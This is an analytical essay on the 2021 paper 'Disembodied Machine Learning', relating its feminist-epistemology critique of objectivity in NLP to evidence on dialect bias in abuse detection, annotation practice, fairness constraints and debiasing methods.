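# "Disembodied Machine Learning" (2021): Waseem and Coauthors on the Illusion of Objectivity in NLP

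## The paper and the theory of knowledge behind it

*Disembodied Machine Learning* (2021) is a short theoretical paper about bias in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that builds systems to analyse or produce human language. Its authors are Zeerak Waseem, then at the University of Sheffield; Smarika Lulz of Humboldt University in Berlin; Joachim Bingel of the firm Hero I/S; and Isabelle Augenstein of the University of Copenhagen. They posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 28 January 2021, in the page layout of the journal *Computational Linguistics* and with the comment "In review". It is eight pages long, including references, and reports no new experiment; the authors argue from feminist theory and from examples in earlier NLP research. According to their personal home page, Waseem now publishes as Zeerak Talat and uses the pronoun "they".

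The argument relies on a few standard terms. A dataset is the collection of examples a program learns from, such as a hundred thousand social media posts. In annotation, people read each post and label it as, say, abusive or harmless. Annotators often disagree, so a project usually settles on one label per post, often by majority vote, and treats this "gold label" as correct. A model is the mathematical function that training produces. Training adjusts the function's many numbers so that it reproduces the labels and can predict labels for posts outside the dataset. Social bias is a system's tendency to treat or portray social groups in ways that disadvantage some of them, as when a filter flags one group's harmless posts more often than another's.

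Waseem and colleagues argue that bias and subjectivity are inescapable in machine learning, so researchers must keep examining the positions they work from and the objectivity they imagine they have. They criticise a habit they see across the field of treating bias as a finite quantity that a researcher can isolate and optimise away. They look for hidden positions in system designers, data and models, and end by advising the field to accept that debiasing corrects only a fraction of the biases present.

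Waseem and colleagues doubt that there is a neutral standard from which a biased system departs. Bias is usually understood as a departure from such a standard, whether that is the correct labels, a neutral sample or an even-handed model. They base their doubt on an essay in feminist theory published more than thirty years before their paper.

### Haraway's argument

The essay is *Situated Knowledges* (1988), by Donna Haraway, a historian and theorist of science. It began as a commentary she gave in 1987 on a book by the philosopher Sandra Harding, and it addresses a dispute among feminist critics of science. Some of them held a strong form of social constructionism, the view that scientific claims are moves in a contest for power and that nobody's perspective has better access to the truth. This view was useful against hostile science, but it also undercut the feminists who used it, because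 their own account of biology would then be one more move in the contest. Haraway also complains that it gave feminists another excuse for not learning physics. Other critics wanted a better science that described the world more accurately. Haraway had little interest in merely showing that science was biased, which "proved too easy anyhow", and she wanted to keep something from both camps. She would grant that every claim to knowledge has a particular history while holding on to "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

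Haraway uses sight as a metaphor for knowledge. She thinks the common picture of objectivity, a clear view from above that belongs to nobody in particular, hides a social difference between marked and unmarked people. When a woman or a colonised person speaks, listeners notice who is speaking and treat the speaker's body and limited point of view as a source of bias. White men occupy the unmarked position, and what they see is taken for how things are. Haraway calls this the God trick, "seeing everything from nowhere".

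Her main example is a centenary volume of the National Geographic Society. One chapter has colour pictures of the outer planets, and the next has pictures of immune cells facing invading viruses. The planet pictures were reassembled from digital signals and colour-enhanced, and the cell pictures were made with lasers and electron microscopes working outside the wavelengths people can see. The book presents this equipment as a triumph of engineering, but it also presents the pictures as if they simply recorded what is there.

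Haraway argues instead that all vision is embodied. Every eye sees from a particular place, through an apparatus that picks out some things and misses others. A dog has few retinal cells for colour and uses a large share of its brain for smell, while an insect's compound eye and a spy satellite's camera produce different pictures of the world again. She states that embodiment need not be organic and that it covers technology, and her list of seeing instruments includes graphics systems linked to artificial intelligence. On this account, no photograph or other product of a machine is unmediated.

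Haraway wants people to acknowledge where their claims come from, as much for the sake of responsibility as for accuracy. Someone who knows who made a picture, with which instrument and for what purpose, can ask what the picture leaves out, look at the same thing from elsewhere, and hold a person to account if the picture does harm. When a claim is presented as if it came from nowhere, critics have no one to hold to account, so Haraway calls such claims irresponsible in the literal sense of "unable to be called into account". Her alternative is situated knowledge, in which people acknowledge the particular and limited position from which they make a claim, so that others can challenge it on that basis.

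Haraway rejects relativism, the idea that every position is as good as any other, as firmly as she rejects the view from above. She calls it "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally" and counts it as another God trick, since a person who declares all positions equal also declines to take one and answer for it. She replaces both with a set of partial views whose holders can be located, who criticise one another and who connect what they see.

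Haraway does favour some positions over others. She thinks people on the losing side of a social order have a decent chance of seeing through the God trick, since they know from experience how an authoritative account can leave things out. But she adds that their standpoints are not "innocent" and need the same critical examination as anyone's, and that outsiders who claim to see through the eyes of the less powerful risk romanticising them or taking over their voice. She also argues that one cannot simply "be" a woman or a colonised person and thereby see well, because seeing from below takes skill, much as microscopy does.

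The essay therefore ends with a doctrine of objectivity. Haraway writes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision", and her goal is better accounts of the world. Later philosophers took up much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, situated knowledge is now the central concept of feminist epistemology, the feminist study of what knowledge is and who gets credited with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists Haraway among the standpoint theorists, who hold that struggle within marginalised lives can yield better knowledge. She denies, however, that there is a single feminist standpoint.

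### What Waseem and colleagues take from Haraway and Mohanty

Talat was using Haraway's phrase in talks about a year before the paper appeared. In February 2020, Talat (2020) gave *Points of Failure*, a talk on software for detecting abusive language, and put "The God trick" on a slide about modelling normative values, or building one set of norms into a system. That November, Thylstrup and Talat (2020) used the paper's main title, *Disembodied Machine Learning*, for a joint talk on designers and data; Nanna Bonde Thylstrup was then at Copenhagen Business School. Talat (2021), *Machine Learning from Nowhere*, followed on 7 January 2021, three weeks before the paper, with slides on designers, data and models, the same three places the paper examines. That title recalls "the view from nowhere", a famous phrase that the philosopher Thomas Nagel used as the title of a 1986 book. The slides quote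 Haraway but do not mention Nagel, Haraway's own notes do not cite him, and neither his name nor the word "nowhere" occurs in the paper.

The paper's third section briefly presents its reading of Haraway. People actively construct knowledge from particular bodies with particular social meanings, including when they call their position "objective". Such a position differs from others only in that its holders deny it is embodied. Waseem and colleagues call it a disembodied position, one that passes for universal because it is unclear whose perspective it is. Because it seems free of context, its holders can apply it in every context and dismiss the experience of people in openly embodied positions as merely particular. The paper's example is a racial slur, the n-word. Someone who attends only to its derogatory use mistakes one position's understanding for the word's meaning and misses the meanings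 that African American communities have made for it.

They cite the feminist theorist Chandra Talpade Mohanty for the step from seeming universal to being imposed on others. In *Under Western Eyes*, Mohanty (1984) examined a series of books about women in the third world and found that many of the writers treated "women" as a single group with shared interests before looking at any particular society, then gathered evidence to match. One method she criticises is counting, as in the argument that the more women wear the veil, the more universal the sexual control of women must be. In Iran, she replies, middle-class women put on the veil during the 1979 revolution in solidarity with working-class women, and the new state later forced all women to wear it, which gave the veil nearly the opposite meaning. She traces such errors to the writers measuring other women against an unstated picture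 of themselves as educated, modern and free. This produced an "average third world woman" who was ignorant, poor and bound by tradition.

The comparison between the veil and the slur is better than the paper's brief citation suggests. In both cases an observer records an outward form, a garment or a string of letters, and interprets it from one position without noticing. A program that learns from words and labels can make the same mistake. Mohanty's version is also useful because it is about method. She says her criticism applies to anyone who uses these methods, including third world writers, so the fault lies in the unstated standard rather than the author's identity.

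Much of what the paper borrows from Haraway is also faithful to her. She argues that the unmarked position hides its body and claims authority over the rest, and that located views reveal things the view from above misses. Her essay also allows for extending the idea from human bodies to data and software, since it treats instruments as embodied too.

Waseem and colleagues keep the word "objective" in quotation marks and use it for a dominant position in disguise. Haraway uses it for nearly the opposite. In her essay, she argues that objectivity should mean located, accountable knowledge, and that the master's standpoint is the only position from which nobody could practise it. A reader who knew her only through the paper could easily think she wanted to abandon objectivity, but she spends most of the essay trying to rescue it.

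The paper also draws a different contrast from Haraway's. She contrasts claims that have a location with claims that hide it. Waseem and colleagues mostly contrast the objective with the subjective, then argue that the objective position is as subjective as the rest. If that is their full argument, a position can be faulted only for concealing its subjectivity, and a company could answer the criticism by publishing a frank statement of its outlook. Haraway anticipated this problem. She writes that "not just any partial perspective will do", and for her even acknowledged, self-critical partiality is not enough.

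Waseem and colleagues similarly narrow Mohanty's argument, and she has complained of other readers doing so. In her original essay, she supported careful, historically specific generalisations. In *“Under Western Eyes” Revisited* (2002), she objects that people misread her as an opponent of all generalisation. She quotes with approval the sociologist Sylvia Walby, who pointed out that Mohanty was claiming to be right and was calling much white Western feminism "not merely different, but wrong". Waseem and colleagues do not say that she opposes all generalisation, but they use only her criticism of imposed universals and leave out the better generalisations she wanted in their place.

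### Grounds for calling one account better

The ideal Haraway was attacking shows most clearly what is lost without her positive account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes how Nagel arrives at the view from nowhere. People first recognise that their perceptions come from things acting on their bodies. They then notice that the same qualities act on other things too and can exist with nobody perceiving them, so the true nature of those qualities need not resemble how they appear. Finally, they try to conceive of that true nature apart from any perspective. For example, a room may feel warm to one person and cold to another, but it has one temperature. Much of the ideal's attraction is that the facts can settle a disagreement between two observers.

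In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel (1986) asks how to combine the detached standpoint with the view from inside a life. He thinks that recent philosophy has suffered from too much objectifying and that the two standpoints cannot always be reconciled, so he is not simply a champion of detachment. Still, anyone who gives up the detached standpoint has to find another way of doing what it does or explain why that need not be done.

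Suppose a post in which one friend addresses another with the reclaimed slur is marked abusive by one group of annotators and harmless by another. Waseem and colleagues can say that each label reflects its annotators' perspective, and that making the first a gold label would hide that perspective. They cannot conclude from those premises alone that the second label is better, but they plainly believe something like that. They object that the derogatory reading misses meanings the word really has, which is a claim about the word and could be true or false.

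Haraway's essay offers material for the missing step. She would ask whether the people behind each label can be found and questioned, whether they admit what they are badly placed to see, how well the label withstands criticism from other positions, and whether the partial views can be joined into something larger. She warns against wholes "built out of summing and subsuming parts", which is a fair description of a majority vote. By these tests, the second group has the stronger case if its members can explain both the friendly use and why outsiders hear an insult, while the first group can explain only the insult. The second group's members could also be wrong about this speaker or this conversation, and Haraway's view allows for that because she treats no standpoint as innocent.

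Philosophers disagree about whether such tests are coherent, a problem they call the bias paradox. The encyclopedia entry *Feminist Epistemology* traces the term to the philosopher Louise Antony in 1993 and explains that accusing someone of bias seems to require already valuing objectivity. Rolin (2006), in *The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology*, finds the same tension in Harding's work. Harding holds that unprivileged social positions tend to yield less partial and less distorted views, and also that all scientific knowledge is socially situated. The first claim appears to need an impartial standard, which the second appears to rule out. Engqvist, writing in *Episteme*, denies that standpoint theories contradict themselves.

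*Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) opens with Haraway's sentence equating feminist objectivity with situated knowledges. Harding proposes a more demanding "strong objectivity", under which researchers examine the social position of the people producing knowledge as critically as they examine the thing studied. For an NLP project, that would mean studying the annotators and designers along with the posts. Waseem and colleagues call for similar reflection, but Harding expects it to make the results more objective.

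None of this undermines the narrower claim that every dataset and model reflects somebody's position, and the authors' advice to be candid about that position depends only on this claim. Their charge that current systems misread marginalised speakers, however, requires a standard for what counts as a misreading. Haraway's essay offered one, though it is disputed.

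## Whose perspectives the paper finds in designers, data and models

Waseem and colleagues look for hidden positions in designers, data and models in turn. They discuss data the most, and some of their examples are much better supported than others.

### Designers

Waseem and colleagues argue that designers project themselves into a system through their choices of data and method. They accept that a diverse team may be quicker to notice when its system discriminates, but add that diversity alone does not make its members examine the position they are working from. A diverse team can still adopt a commonly used dataset without discussing whose judgements its labels record.

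*Disembodied Machine Learning* gives no example of a designer's position reaching a finished system, but Waseem's early work supplies one. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, describe a dataset that Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. Waseem and Hovy collected 130,000 tweets containing any of seventeen terms they considered hateful. They labelled a sample themselves, using guidelines inspired by critical race theory, and asked a gender studies student to check the labels for bias. Although this is more self-scrutiny than most teams attempt, most of the tweets they labelled sexist came from arguments about an Australian television show, and most of the racist ones were anti-Muslim. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that a single user had written 99%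 of the racist tweets. When Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on ordinary tweets, it labelled almost nothing as racist. They suspect that the training examples contained too little anti-black language. Waseem and Hovy could have discovered this quickly by counting what their search terms brought in, but might not have discovered it by reflecting on their politics.

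### Data

Waseem and colleagues list four ways a perspective can enter a dataset: the source of the texts, the sampling method, the annotation guidelines and the choice of annotators. A keyword search, for instance, selects texts by people who use those keywords. The guidelines define what counts as abuse, and the annotators also apply their own sense of it.

The paper's first language example is translation. The English words "doctor" and "nurse" don't specify gender, but a translator into German usually has to choose one. The stereotypical output is *Arzt*, a male doctor, and *Krankenschwester*, a female nurse. Waseem and colleagues call the position behind this patriarchal, since it gives the more prestigious job to men, and they note that each translation is right only in some contexts. German speakers traditionally use the masculine noun when they do not know someone's gender, which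 could explain *Arzt* but not *Krankenschwester*, because the masculine noun for a nurse is *Krankenpfleger*. Only the stereotype explains both translations, and a system that follows it can score well on a test that accepts only one translation per sentence.

The next example is text simplification, in which researchers build programs that replace hard words with easy ones. They train these programs on words that annotators have marked as difficult or simple. Waseem and colleagues object that a majority cannot decide which words are difficult, because difficulty depends on the reader. A Spanish speaker learning English may find "edifice" easier than "building" because it resembles *edificio*, and a reader with dyslexia may struggle with both. Bingel had already helped to build the obvious remedy, a simplification tool that adapts to its user. This works because the tool can give each reader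 a different answer, which a platform cannot do when it must either remove a post or leave it up for everyone.

### Abuse detection

The paper's best-supported example is the labeling of the n-word. In 2017 Davidson and a different group of colleagues released a dataset of 24,783 tweets. They had searched Twitter for terms from a crowdsourced list of hate speech and paid crowdworkers to label each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. Waseem, Bingel and James Thorne complained in 2018 that almost every use of the n-word in the dataset was labeled hate speech or offensive. "Disembodied Machine Learning" attributes this to "a white perspective of respectability".

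Davidson and colleagues replied to the 2018 criticism, agreeing that moderators should not penalise African Americans for using the word. But they objected that the critics had avoided harder questions, such as what a moderator should do when a white user says it to a black user, and how much their relationship should matter. Waseem and colleagues cite this article for its point about biased sampling and do not discuss these questions.

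In 2016, Waseem had compared amateur annotators with feminist and anti-racist activists, treating the activists as experts on the subject. The activists labelled 6,909 tweets, of which 2,876 had already been labelled for the Waseem and Hovy dataset and the rest came from the same collection. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) report in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that the amateurs, even with training, labelled more text as hate speech than the experts did. So the choice of annotators changes the labels, though this result alone does not show whose labels were fairer.

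Sap and colleagues studied the 2017 dataset and a larger one, of about 100,000 tweets, by Antigoni-Maria Founta and others. They used a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them. In both datasets, tweets that scored high tended to have negative labels. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the 2017 data and 0.35 for "abusive" in the Founta data. They then trained a classifier on each dataset. The one trained on the 2017 data flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9% of the inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. The correlations could mean that tweets in the dialect really were more abusive, though Sap and colleagues say they assume otherwise. The false flags are harder to explain that way, because annotators had labeled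 those tweets inoffensive.

They also tested whether annotators judge tweets differently when they know the dialect. Three groups of crowdworkers, about three quarters of them white, rated 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another saw the tweet with its estimated dialect, and the third saw the tweet with its author's likely race. The group that saw only the tweet judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of answers. This fell to 33.1% in the group shown the dialect and 30.1% in the group shown the likely race. The result fits the paper's claim that a label depends on the annotator's perspective. However, the instructions for the two informed groups also told them that African American English speakers consider certain words harmless, including the n-word, so some workers may just have followed this hint.

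Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five datasets, including the 2017 one and both of Waseem's. They ran each classifier on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in African American English and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. They then repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the n-word spelled with a final "-a". The table gives the share of tweets that each classifier put in the main negative categories.

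| Training data and label | African American English | White-aligned English | Ratio | Ratio among tweets with the n-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Waseem's activists: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Davidson 2017: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Davidson 2017: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
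| Founta: hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The gaps are much smaller among tweets that share the word, and for hate speech in the 2017 data the direction reverses, so vocabulary seems to account for much of the difference. Davidson and colleagues think the 2017 search over-sampled African American English because some of its keywords were common in that dialect. They also concede that nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse, so they cannot rule out a real difference between the two groups.

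The activists' data are the most interesting case for Waseem and colleagues' argument. Davidson and colleagues conclude from the twofold gap that activists may be as prone to bias as anyone else. But the activists labelled tweets collected with the original seventeen search terms, so some of the gap may come from the sampling. Either way, a project that replaces only its annotators addresses just one of the four ways a position can enter the data.

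### What a majority vote does

An invented example shows how, under a majority vote, the label treated as correct can depend on who the annotators are. Ten people label the same 100 posts as abusive or harmless. Two of them belong to the dialect community that wrote the posts. All ten agree on 80 posts, but on the other 20, the eight outsiders choose "abusive" and the two insiders choose "harmless". The majority decides, so the gold label for all 20 is "abusive".

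Suppose a developer then tests two classifiers. One agrees with the outsiders on every post and scores 100%. The other agrees with the insiders on every post and scores 80%, because it matches the gold label only on the 80 posts where the two groups agree. The developer will naturally choose the first. If the project had hired eight insiders and two outsiders, the scores would have been reversed, even with the same posts and the same opinions in each group. A larger panel in the same proportions would not help, because 80 outsiders would still outvote 20 insiders.

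The example does not settle which group is right about the 20 posts. It also assumes that insiders agree with each other, and Chance and colleagues found that they often do not. They asked members of the relevant communities to judge 100 posts for each of three slurs that some members have reclaimed. For the n-word, agreement among the six annotators was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With so few annotators, all recruited through networks for AI researchers such as Black in AI, the figure may not hold for Black Americans generally. Still, it is a reason not to speak of a single insider reading, as the paper's phrase about "the particularised experiences of black bodies" comes close to doing.

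For *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), Dorn, Chance and colleagues collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they counted only the labels of insiders, meaning Black annotators fluent in the dialect. Among tweets that contained no anger by this standard, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected it in 60% of those heavy in dialect and 25% of the others. The four best models also agreed more with outsiders than with insiders about anger, joy and disgust, but more with insiders about love. These comparisons come close to directly measuring whose perspective a model reproduces, but they rely on three insiders, and only one or two of them judged each dialect-heavy tweet.

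### Dialect bias in large language models

Researchers still find dialect gaps now that developers have moved from small classifiers to large language models. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open-weight models 260 statements in several varieties of English, with the same meaning in each. The prompts presented the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and the researchers measured how probable each model made adjectives such as "shady" or "reliable". Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more probable after African American English than after standard English, and in the roommate setting all ten models leaned this way. The effect is small, though, and only modestly larger than what the same method produced for trivial differences, such as liking red or blue. Some opposites, such as "dirty" and "clean", both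 became more probable for African American English speakers as roommates. The consistency across models is therefore better evidence than the size of the average effect.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models on tweets in African American English. Given the first part of a tweet, all six tended to favour a standard English continuation over one in the dialect. When the models classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral, they labelled the dialect and standard versions differently in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Another language model had written the standard versions, so changes in meaning may explain some of those differences.

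In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on reclaimed slurs, using the 300 posts from the study of community annotators. None reliably matched the community's judgement, and all did worst on the n-word. Agreement among the annotators was 0.06, so some of that shortfall must come from the annotations used to judge the systems, not the systems themselves. The general-purpose models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the audit does not show how those newer systems would do.

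### Word classes

Waseem and colleagues extend the argument to part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The usual labels for English come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of tagged text from 1993. Waseem and colleagues say these labels are based on a linguistic theory that fits the kind of English its makers observed better than it fits slang or other varieties. For instance, the verbs in "she runs" and "they run" get different tags. Speakers of African American English often leave off the "-s", so an annotator who sees "she run" has to decide whether to tag the verb by its form or its subject.

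This is plausible, but they offer no measurements for it. They also claim that researchers force English tags on other languages, but the article they cite is about detecting aggression in text. There is better evidence that the tools fail on dialect. Dorn and colleagues, for example, had to adjust some of their methods because standard language-processing toolkits are inaccurate on African American English. Yet a program trained mostly on newspaper prose could make such errors even if the set of tags suited the dialect perfectly. To show that the tags are at fault, someone would have to find distinctions in the dialect that the tags cannot record, then show that missing them matters. In abuse detection, wrong labels have a clear consequence, since people lose their posts.

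### Models

The paper places models on a range from "globally" to "locally" acting. A globally acting model merges a word's senses and treats the word much the same everywhere. The word-counting classifiers above are near this end. In a simple model that Sap and colleagues trained on the Founta data, two forms of the n-word counted more heavily towards "hateful" than any other words. A locally acting model, such as Google's BERT, processes a word together with its neighbours, so the same word can count differently in a threat and in a greeting.

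Waseem and colleagues suggest two ways to make a model more local. One is transfer learning, in which developers train a model on a large body of general text before training it on the labelled examples. The general text may teach the model something about a dialect that the labelled examples cover badly, although Waseem and colleagues admit that it may also contain little of that dialect. The other is to train the model to label a post and, at the same time, predict something about its author, such as a demographic attribute. What the model learns from predicting the attribute can then inform its labels.

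Later results give limited support to both ideas. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review a 2021 test of two context-reading models and two commercial services. All four labelled most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs hateful, with accuracies between roughly 18% and 40%, but classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. If so, a model can process the whole sentence and still reproduce the position of its training data. The sentence also doesn't always contain the answer, which may depend on who is speaking to whom. Waseem and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that by "context" they mean only the sentence.

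Predicting the author's attributes would supply some of the missing context, but only as a guess from the text, and it is unclear whether a model would use that guess well. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three language models rated tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. They rated African American English lower than standard English with the same intent, and naming the dialect in the prompt generally widened the gap. Telling Sap and colleagues' human annotators the dialect had the opposite effect, though they had also received the hint about harmless words. Such hints help models less. Chance and Chang found that adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

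The paper uses "embodiment" in several senses, which makes this part harder to assess. A designer is embodied by having a body and a place in society. Data are embodied because people in such places produced them. A model "embodies" its data because it is limited to them. Waseem and colleagues then say that positions missing from the training data "become disembodied". Earlier in the paper, a disembodied position was the dominant one, whose holders go unnamed in what the paper calls the God trick. Here the word describes people whom the dataset leaves out, and who may have no power at all. These uses also call for different responses. A designer can explain and defend a choice, a dataset needs a record of who wrote and labelled it, and a model needs tests on the people its data omit.

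In a footnote in the same part, Waseem and colleagues argue that machine learning contradicts itself by claiming objectivity while tacitly accepting, through domain adaptation and transfer learning, that its data has limits. Domain adaptation is the practice of adjusting a model trained on one kind of text, such as news, to work on another, such as tweets. Researchers would have no reason to do this if they thought one dataset represented all language, so the practice could equally show that the field already treats data as local. Two of the paper's authors, Waseem and Bingel, had done such work themselves in a 2018 chapter with Thorne on transferring hate speech detection between domains. A narrower complaint would be easier to defend, namely that researchers who adapt a model from news to tweets expect the language to change but may still assume that "abusive" means the same thing to everyone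 who labels it.

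## The argument that bias cannot simply be removed

Much of the research on bias in machine learning tries to remove any positions that enter a system through its designers, data and models. Waseem and colleagues think this approach is based on a mistaken idea of what bias is.

Waseem and coauthors sort earlier research into mapping, quantification and mitigation. Mapping is mostly documentation. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed "data statements", in which the makers of a dataset describe how they collected and labelled it, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", which describe a model's intended use and how it behaves for different populations. Quantification means measuring disparities. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for example, found that commercial facial recognition systems did worst on women with dark skin. Mitigation means changing a system to reduce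 such disparities, and the paper mainly criticizes mitigation that treats bias as "a finite quantity in the model".

### Mitigation as a formula

One of the two works that Waseem and colleagues cite for this view is *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), in which Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues train programs to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. Ordinary training looks for the decision rule with the fewest errors. Agarwal and colleagues look for the rule with the fewest errors among those that treat groups similarly enough. In its simplest version, which researchers call demographic parity, the problem is:

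$$\min_{h}\; P[h(X)\neq Y]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bigl|P[h(X)=1\mid A=a]-P[h(X)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon\;\text{ for every group } a$$

Here X is what the lender knows about an applicant, A is the applicant's group, h(X) is the decision (1 for approval), and Y is the label (whether the applicant would repay). The first part is the share of wrong decisions. The second part requires each group's approval rate to be within ε of the overall rate.

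If 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan and 40 of 100 in another would, a lender who could predict this perfectly would approve 60% of the first group, 40% of the second and 50% overall. Each group's rate would be 10 points from the overall rate. If ε, the largest gap allowed, is 0.10, the lender need not change anything. If ε is smaller, the lender has to reject some people who would repay or approve some who would not.

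| ε | Approved, first group | Approved, second group | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

With ε at 0.05, the lender in the table refuses five people who would repay and lends to five who would not. The lender could also meet the limit by refusing ten applicants from the first group who would repay and doing nothing for the second group. Both solutions get the same score under the formula.

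Agarwal and colleagues solve the problem as a game between two players. One player picks the classifier with the lowest total penalty, and the other raises the penalty for breaking the limit wherever the breach is worst. Over many rounds, the mixture of classifiers picked so far approaches the most accurate mixture that stays within the limit. They tried values of ε from 0.001 to 0.1 on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, the bar exam and Dutch census records. Almost all the methods they compared greatly reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although the Dutch data were a partial exception.

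The method works, but somebody has to make four choices before it can start. One is how to group people. Agarwal and colleagues sorted everyone into white and non-white in one test, and kept only black and white people in two others. Another is which labels to use. The formula treats the labels as true, although a record of reoffending can include only the offences the authorities found out about.

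The choice of measure matters at least as much. Agarwal and colleagues also use "equalised odds", which compares approval rates only among people with the same label. The perfect lender in the example approves everyone who would repay, in both groups, so by this measure there is no bias to remove. By demographic parity, the same decisions leave each group's approval rate 10 points from the overall rate. Equalised odds is also only as reliable as the labels, so the classifier that always sided with the outsiders in the majority-vote example would satisfy it perfectly.

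Finally, someone has to choose ε, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.05 to 0.10. US employment regulators have a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. A lender who approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other would fail this test, while approval rates of 55% and 45% would pass.

Waseem and colleagues are right that these choices express somebody's position. They are less fair to Agarwal and colleagues, who promise only to satisfy a definition of fairness that the user supplies and warn that their guarantees become empty if the user demands contradictory definitions.

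### What debiasing leaves behind

A measure of bias can also miss most of the bias. Word embeddings, which many language programs used before the current large models, represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses lie close together. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues treated the difference between "he" and "she" as a gender direction and measured a word's bias by how far it lay along that direction. They then set that distance to zero for words such as "nurse" whose definitions don't specify a gender, which eliminated the bias in those words by their measure.

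Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender elsewhere in the embeddings. They took the 500 words that leaned most male before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most female, then had a program split them into two clusters using only their debiased positions. The clusters matched the words' original gender lean 92.5% of the time. In a second set of embeddings, which other researchers had trained from the start to isolate gender, the match was 85.6%. Gonen and Goldberg then trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original lean with 88.9% accuracy for the first set and 96.5% for the second, compared with 50% for guessing. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

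Waseem and colleagues cite this result, which supports their complaint about measures. But both debiasing methods relied on nearly the same definition of bias. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that researchers also need to consider other aspects of bias, which is a reason to improve the measures. They did not test whether the leftover information harms anyone, though they warn that a résumé filter could pick it up.

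More recent work suggests that a model's biased treatment of a group can be reduced without removing its information about that group. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected internal features of Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from Google. This reduced the model's stereotypes about race, gender and professions, and the model could still recognise the demographics that names suggest. For stereotypes about education, however, one way of choosing the features made the bias worse. Removing the information itself remains hard. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that nine open-weight models, given résumés without the obvious identifying details, correctly inferred the candidate's ethnic or cultural group about 76% of the time overall. When the clues were faintest, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

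Results on debiasing vary widely. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four techniques on ten models in 160 experiments, each targeting bias about race, religion, gender or profession. Their score combined coherent language with an even balance between stereotypes and their opposites. The score for the targeted bias significantly improved in only 20.6% of cases, and scores for the other biases significantly worsened in 31.5% of comparisons, though some of the worsening was in coherence. The models were small, with at most seven billion parameters. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) had much more success with methods adapted from psychological research on reducing prejudice in people. They brought average bias on their benchmarks as low as 2% while the model kept 90% accuracy on reasoning tests, and bias also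 fell on dimensions they had not targeted.

The most useful test of the paper's argument comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. In simple tests, a prompt telling the models not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points even with the same prompts. The gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, which one would not expect from the account in "Disembodied Machine Learning" of a dominant white and patriarchal position. Karvonen and Marks then found the directions inside the models that corresponded to race and gender, and moved the models' representation of each candidate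 to a neutral midpoint along them. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below one.

### From choices to "near-impossible"

The abstract of *Disembodied Machine Learning* says that "addressing and mitigating biases is near-impossible". The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

1. People make choices at every stage of building a system.
2. Each choice reflects the position of the people who made it.
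3. A position that shapes a system is a bias.
4. Every system is therefore biased, and no amount of work will produce one that is not.
5. Mitigating bias is therefore near-impossible.

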